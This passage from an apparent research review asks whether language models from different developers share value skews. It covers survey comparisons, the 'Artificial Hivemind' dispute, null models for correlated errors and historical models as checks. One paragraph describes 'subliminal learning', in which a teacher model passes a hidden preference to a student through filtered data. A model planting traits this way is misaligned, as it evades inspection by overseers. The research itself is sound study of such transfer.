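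Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked models to answer 101 World Values Survey questions as a person from a given country, which is closer to playing a citizen than advising a user is. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B on 13 combinations of country and language. The models' average distances from the country's answers were 0.31, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.30 respectively, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. All four had trouble with questions about democracy and trust in institutions, which matter a lot in deliberations about public policy.

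Models can be equally far from a country's answers without being wrong in the same direction. Each model gave a single answer per question, and no single answer can match a population whose members disagree, so any model would show some distance. Asking the models to predict how a person from that country would answer, rather than answer as that person, cut GPT-5.4's distance to 0.27 but left Claude's at 0.29.

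### Differences between developers

There is also evidence that models from different developers have distinct values. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), 21 models from six companies rated the wrongness of 116 short scenes, such as a girl taking the car after her curfew against her father's orders. A representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes in an earlier study.

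Most models judged harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than the American public did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly, a pattern typical of American liberals. At almost every company, the larger and newer models differed more from the public in this direction. The models also clustered by company. OpenAI's were particularly lenient about disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the public.

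Kirgis's results contain both a c term and d terms, and c seems to grow as models improve. They also qualify the finding about Chinese models, which can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still be quite far from the average American. The evidence is limited to one human sample, published in 2015, and Kirgis calls the results preliminary.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gives the clearest case of independence between different developers' models. It recorded which values models expressed in their answers. When Grok 4 expressed a value, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was hardly more likely to express the same one, whereas models from the same company tended to match. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the most capable models had tightly concentrated value profiles that were stable across families, but that successive releases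 in a family had different ones.

These studies measure different things, which may explain much of their disagreement. Two models can weigh loyalty differently and mention different values in their answers, yet both advise a Nigerian woman to put her career first. A deliberation that ends in a vote depends mostly on which option the models recommend, and the evidence for a shared skew is stronger for recommendations than for the other two measures.

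### Where shared leanings could come from

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one example of each of 95 categories, and to pick any word at all. Asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. In an older survey of American students, 31% thought of oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text. The best evidence that this overlap matters comes from models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training.

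To find where this convergence began, Parikh tested base models, which have learned only to continue text and have not been trained as assistants. From a shortlist of about six popular answers in each category, these models ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers, then made models give that answer much more often. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the most common one rose from 23% to 54%. Later training stages made little difference. The preference therefore seems to come from the text that base models learn from, and fine-tuning seems to make models express it more consistently.

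Word frequency alone doesn't explain the habit, because the models' favourite was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. A preference for oaks also doesn't prove anything about values. The models agreed far less when asked to name a virtue, with "honesty" making up only 23% of the answers.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) also points to common training material. Four models answered questions about 300 writing systems and made errors in almost the same directions. Nakayashiki and Watanabe, however, found that models from different countries agreed slightly more about which sentences matter in a document than models from the same country did, and they treat this as evidence against shared text as an explanation. That inference seems too quick, because Chinese and American developers may well use much of the same web text, in which case shared text would not make models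 from the same country agree more.

Training on human ratings is another possible source of shared values. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched the human ratings less well where people's preferences differed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that everyone has the same idea of quality. If several companies make that assumption and employ similar raters, their models might learn similar tastes.

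The evidence that ratings produce a shared skew is weaker than the evidence that text does, though. In Parikh's tests, the training stages that use preferences had little effect. Training after the base model can also make models differ more. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 trained from the same base model had different favourite answers in 40 of 96 categories. Kirgis's clusters by company are also consistent with this, so this later training may contribute more to d than to c.

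Finally, one model can learn from another's outputs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats an experiment by Cloud and colleagues on the transfer of preferences through unrelated data. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to the preference, so inspecting the remaining data would not reveal it, and train a "student" copy of the same model on that data. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students in the original experiment named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

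That kind of transfer works reliably mainly when teacher and student share a base model, which rival companies' models don't. But *Imprinting* (2026) reports that ordinary task training can pass a teacher's dispositions to students with different base models. A developer who trains on a competitor's answers might therefore import some of its values. This could have contributed to Chinese models' lean toward American values, although Haslett and colleagues' design can't separate this effect from that of training on the same web text.

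The remedy depends on where the shared skew comes from. If fine-tuning created it, a team could look for models with unusual fine-tuning, but those models would have the skew too if it came from the pretraining text.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

Researchers also disagree about how much models converge. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is identical. For example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues concluded that combining models may not produce real diversity.

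Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores only with those for responses to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. They reanalysed data from 43 of the original models and compared only responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range Jiang and colleagues had reported between models. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence.

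Part of the effect remained, since the original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But the original pairs came from one model answering repeatedly, so this is stronger evidence that a model repeats itself than that models from different developers agree.

Schaeffer and colleagues' critique doesn't show that models are diverse, either. They found no two-cluster pattern because one metaphor for time dominated. The river appeared in 90.2% of the original responses and the weaver family in 3.3%. These responses still need to be compared with those of people, who also like the river metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

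Similar text is a poor measure of similar values in a simulated deliberation. An agent arguing for the reactors and one arguing against them would both mention cost, safety and nearby residents, and their arguments could easily score above 0.7 for similarity. Parikh's method avoids this problem by counting exact matches and comparing them with human answers. It still finds strong convergence, though only on one-word answers. A team can avoid the problem in much the same way by comparing votes instead of transcripts.

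### Agreement that needs no shared cause

To claim that models agree too much, a researcher needs a null model, which describes how much independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of null model can determine whether the models appear to agree too much.

Take two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly. A simple null model says they should both be right or both be wrong on

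0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy, with each model right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 50% of the time. Two models that answer independently would then match on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. Under the simple null model, the extra eight points would look like evidence of a shared cause.

Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the HELM leaderboard data behind *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* using a null model that allowed for question difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

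Their first theorem shows how far such explanations can go. Let y be a pattern of right (1) and wrong (0) answers from m models, and P(y) the share of questions that produce it. Whatever P is, there's a way to assign each question a set of probabilities (p_1, …, p_m), one per model, so that the models answer independently given those probabilities and still produce exactly P. In symbols, for some distribution H of the probabilities,

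P(y) = ∫ ∏_j p_j^(y_j) (1 − p_j)^(1 − y_j) dH(p_1, …, p_m)

The simplest way to see this is to choose probabilities that match the data. If models A and B were right on a question and C was wrong, we can set their probabilities of being right to 1, 1 and 0. Each model's answer then depends only on its own probability, so given these probabilities, no model's answer provides information about another's. With m models there are at most 2^m patterns of right and wrong answers, so H needs at most 2^m sets of probabilities.

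"Difficulty" here can vary by model, so the same question can be easy for one and impossible for another. If each question had the same difficulty for every model, the theorem would fail, because independent answers could then never be negatively correlated. But if difficulty can vary without limit, it only restates the data and doesn't explain it. The theorem shows that we can't tell from agreement alone whether models share anything. Researchers have to decide in advance which patterns count as ordinary difficulty and which as a shared fault.

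The experiments also show a problem that directly affects c. Researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from the same models they are studying, so a question that all of them get wrong looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation fell to the level of noise, and it reappeared as they added models from other developers. The same thing happened with 40 versions of one algorithm that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. Sharing is hardest to detect when all the models are alike, because there is no model that differs from them, gets the question right and shows that it wasn't hard.

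On a value question, the strength of the arguments takes the place of difficulty. If six models favour halting the reactors, the cause could be a shared skew or a better case for halting. Only the sum h + c can be observed, so the data can't show how much each term contributes.

Information from outside the models can distinguish between explanations for their agreement. Kohli's nine-model test, for example, used human annotators' disagreement to account for difficulty, and the models' errors still overlapped far more than independent errors would have. The surveys that Haslett and colleagues used provide this outside information for values. Where no such data exist, Jo and colleagues advise researchers to include varied language models, justify several null models before looking at the results, and check whether the conclusion holds under all of them. On a leaderboard of 451 mostly open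 models, they found sharing that followed developers and model families, but they couldn't tell whether the same was true on HELM.

### What agreement between models proves

Biologists and philosophers of science had this argument long before language models existed. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) noted that every mathematical model of a population leaves things out and is therefore false. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

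Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, replied that inferring truth from agreement among models works only in special circumstances. If we know that one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement may reflect something the models share rather than the world. Orzack and Sober also complained that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*). Levins answered that they were applying formal analysis to a question that belongs to the history and practice of science.

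The word "independent" carries most of the weight, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of M models is right with probability a. With probability q, something they share makes them all give the same answer, which is right with probability a. Otherwise they answer independently. If all M models agree, the chance that they are right is

[qa + (1 − q)a^M] / [qa + (1 − q)a^M + q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − a)^M]

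With a = 0.7 and six models, this gives:

| Chance that the models share an answer (q) | Chance that six agreeing models are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 85.2% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the models agree because of a shared cause reduces near-certainty to moderate confidence. If the chance is one in two, agreement among six models is barely stronger evidence than one model's answer. This illustrative calculation assumes that models are right more often than not. If their shared leaning is usually wrong on some type of question, unanimity on those questions is a reason for doubt.

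Climate science faces a similar problem, because researchers often treat agreement among models as a sign of accuracy. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether agreement on a prediction makes it likely to be true, should greatly increase confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She concluded that the arguments she considered did not establish any of these for the climate models of the time. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) had already pointed out that climate modellers relied on agreement without evaluating how independent their models were.

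Dethier accepts Parker's conclusion where the competing predictions overlap, as ranges of warming often do, but thinks agreement between models can count as evidence where the predictions exclude each other. "Most citizens would support the reactors" and "most would oppose them" exclude each other, yet the six Shin-Kori models agreed on one of them and were wrong, so exclusivity isn't enough if the models share a skew. Harris, in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues more broadly that the defence of Levins's method from probability theory fails because it needs a kind of independence that models can't feasibly have.

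Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement between the models Levins had in mind. A biologist can list the assumptions behind two equations and see which ones they share. Nobody can do this for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and developers publish little about their training data. Climate models share some physics that there is good reason to believe, but the web text that language models share gives much less reason to trust their agreement about what Koreans would want after three days of discussion.

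### Models trained on different text

Human data are still the direct way to measure c. Where none exist, the best substitute may be a model trained on different text.

Such models now exist, though researchers built many of them to study history or to test forecasts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish texts from before 1918 and describes several others, including TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1913, and the Ranke-4B models, which have training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models including Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a much smaller model with a cutoff of 1875.

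Suppose TypewriterLM and several current models all concluded that grown children owe their parents financial support. If no modern material had entered TypewriterLM's training, neither recent web text nor training on chatbots' answers could explain the agreement. TypewriterLM's agreement would be stronger evidence than that of another model trained on this decade's internet. It still wouldn't be fully independent evidence, because current models are trained on old books too.

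Disagreement would be much harder to interpret than agreement. A model trained only on text up to 1913 may reject a woman's right to work after marriage because its sources did. Its disagreement with GPT-5.4 would then reflect a century of moral change rather than a fault in either model. The test also suits only questions that people were already debating by 1913, which excludes topics such as nuclear power.

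Historical models are also weak. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, the instruction-trained version of Talkie-1930 scored 22.6% on knowledge questions, against 98.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Base models only continue text, so they need further training to play a citizen in a discussion. If a modern chatbot writes the examples for that training, it could pass on the leanings that the test is meant to exclude.

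Models with more recent cutoffs avoid some of these problems. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes ChronoGPT, a series with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. Versions from before chatbots became common can't have learned from chatbots' answers, so if they already leaned towards individualist advice, copying couldn't be the original cause. If the lean appeared only in later versions, copying could explain it, but so could changes in what people wrote.

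Models trained on a single language could help show whether shared values come from overlapping training text or from a common training method. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which trained a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, cites Goldfish, a set of single-language models covering 350 languages. A team could put World Values Survey questions to the Polish, Hindi and Yoruba models and compare each model's answers with those of people who speak its language. If all three differed from their speakers in the same direction as GPT-5.4 and Claude, overlapping text would be a poor explanation and the training method a more likely one. If each matched its own speakers better than the large models did, that would point to the text. Models trained on small collections may answer too erratically for either pattern to appear.

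The easiest check uses the intermediate versions of open models such as OLMo. In Parikh's work, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model was asked 199 times to pick a word and never gave "serendipity", the most common answer across the 105 models. After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the top answer, at 14%, although it appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples. A team could trace a model's position on nuclear power or filial duty through the same stages to find where a leaning enters, but it would still need people's answers to the question to judge whether the leaning is an error.
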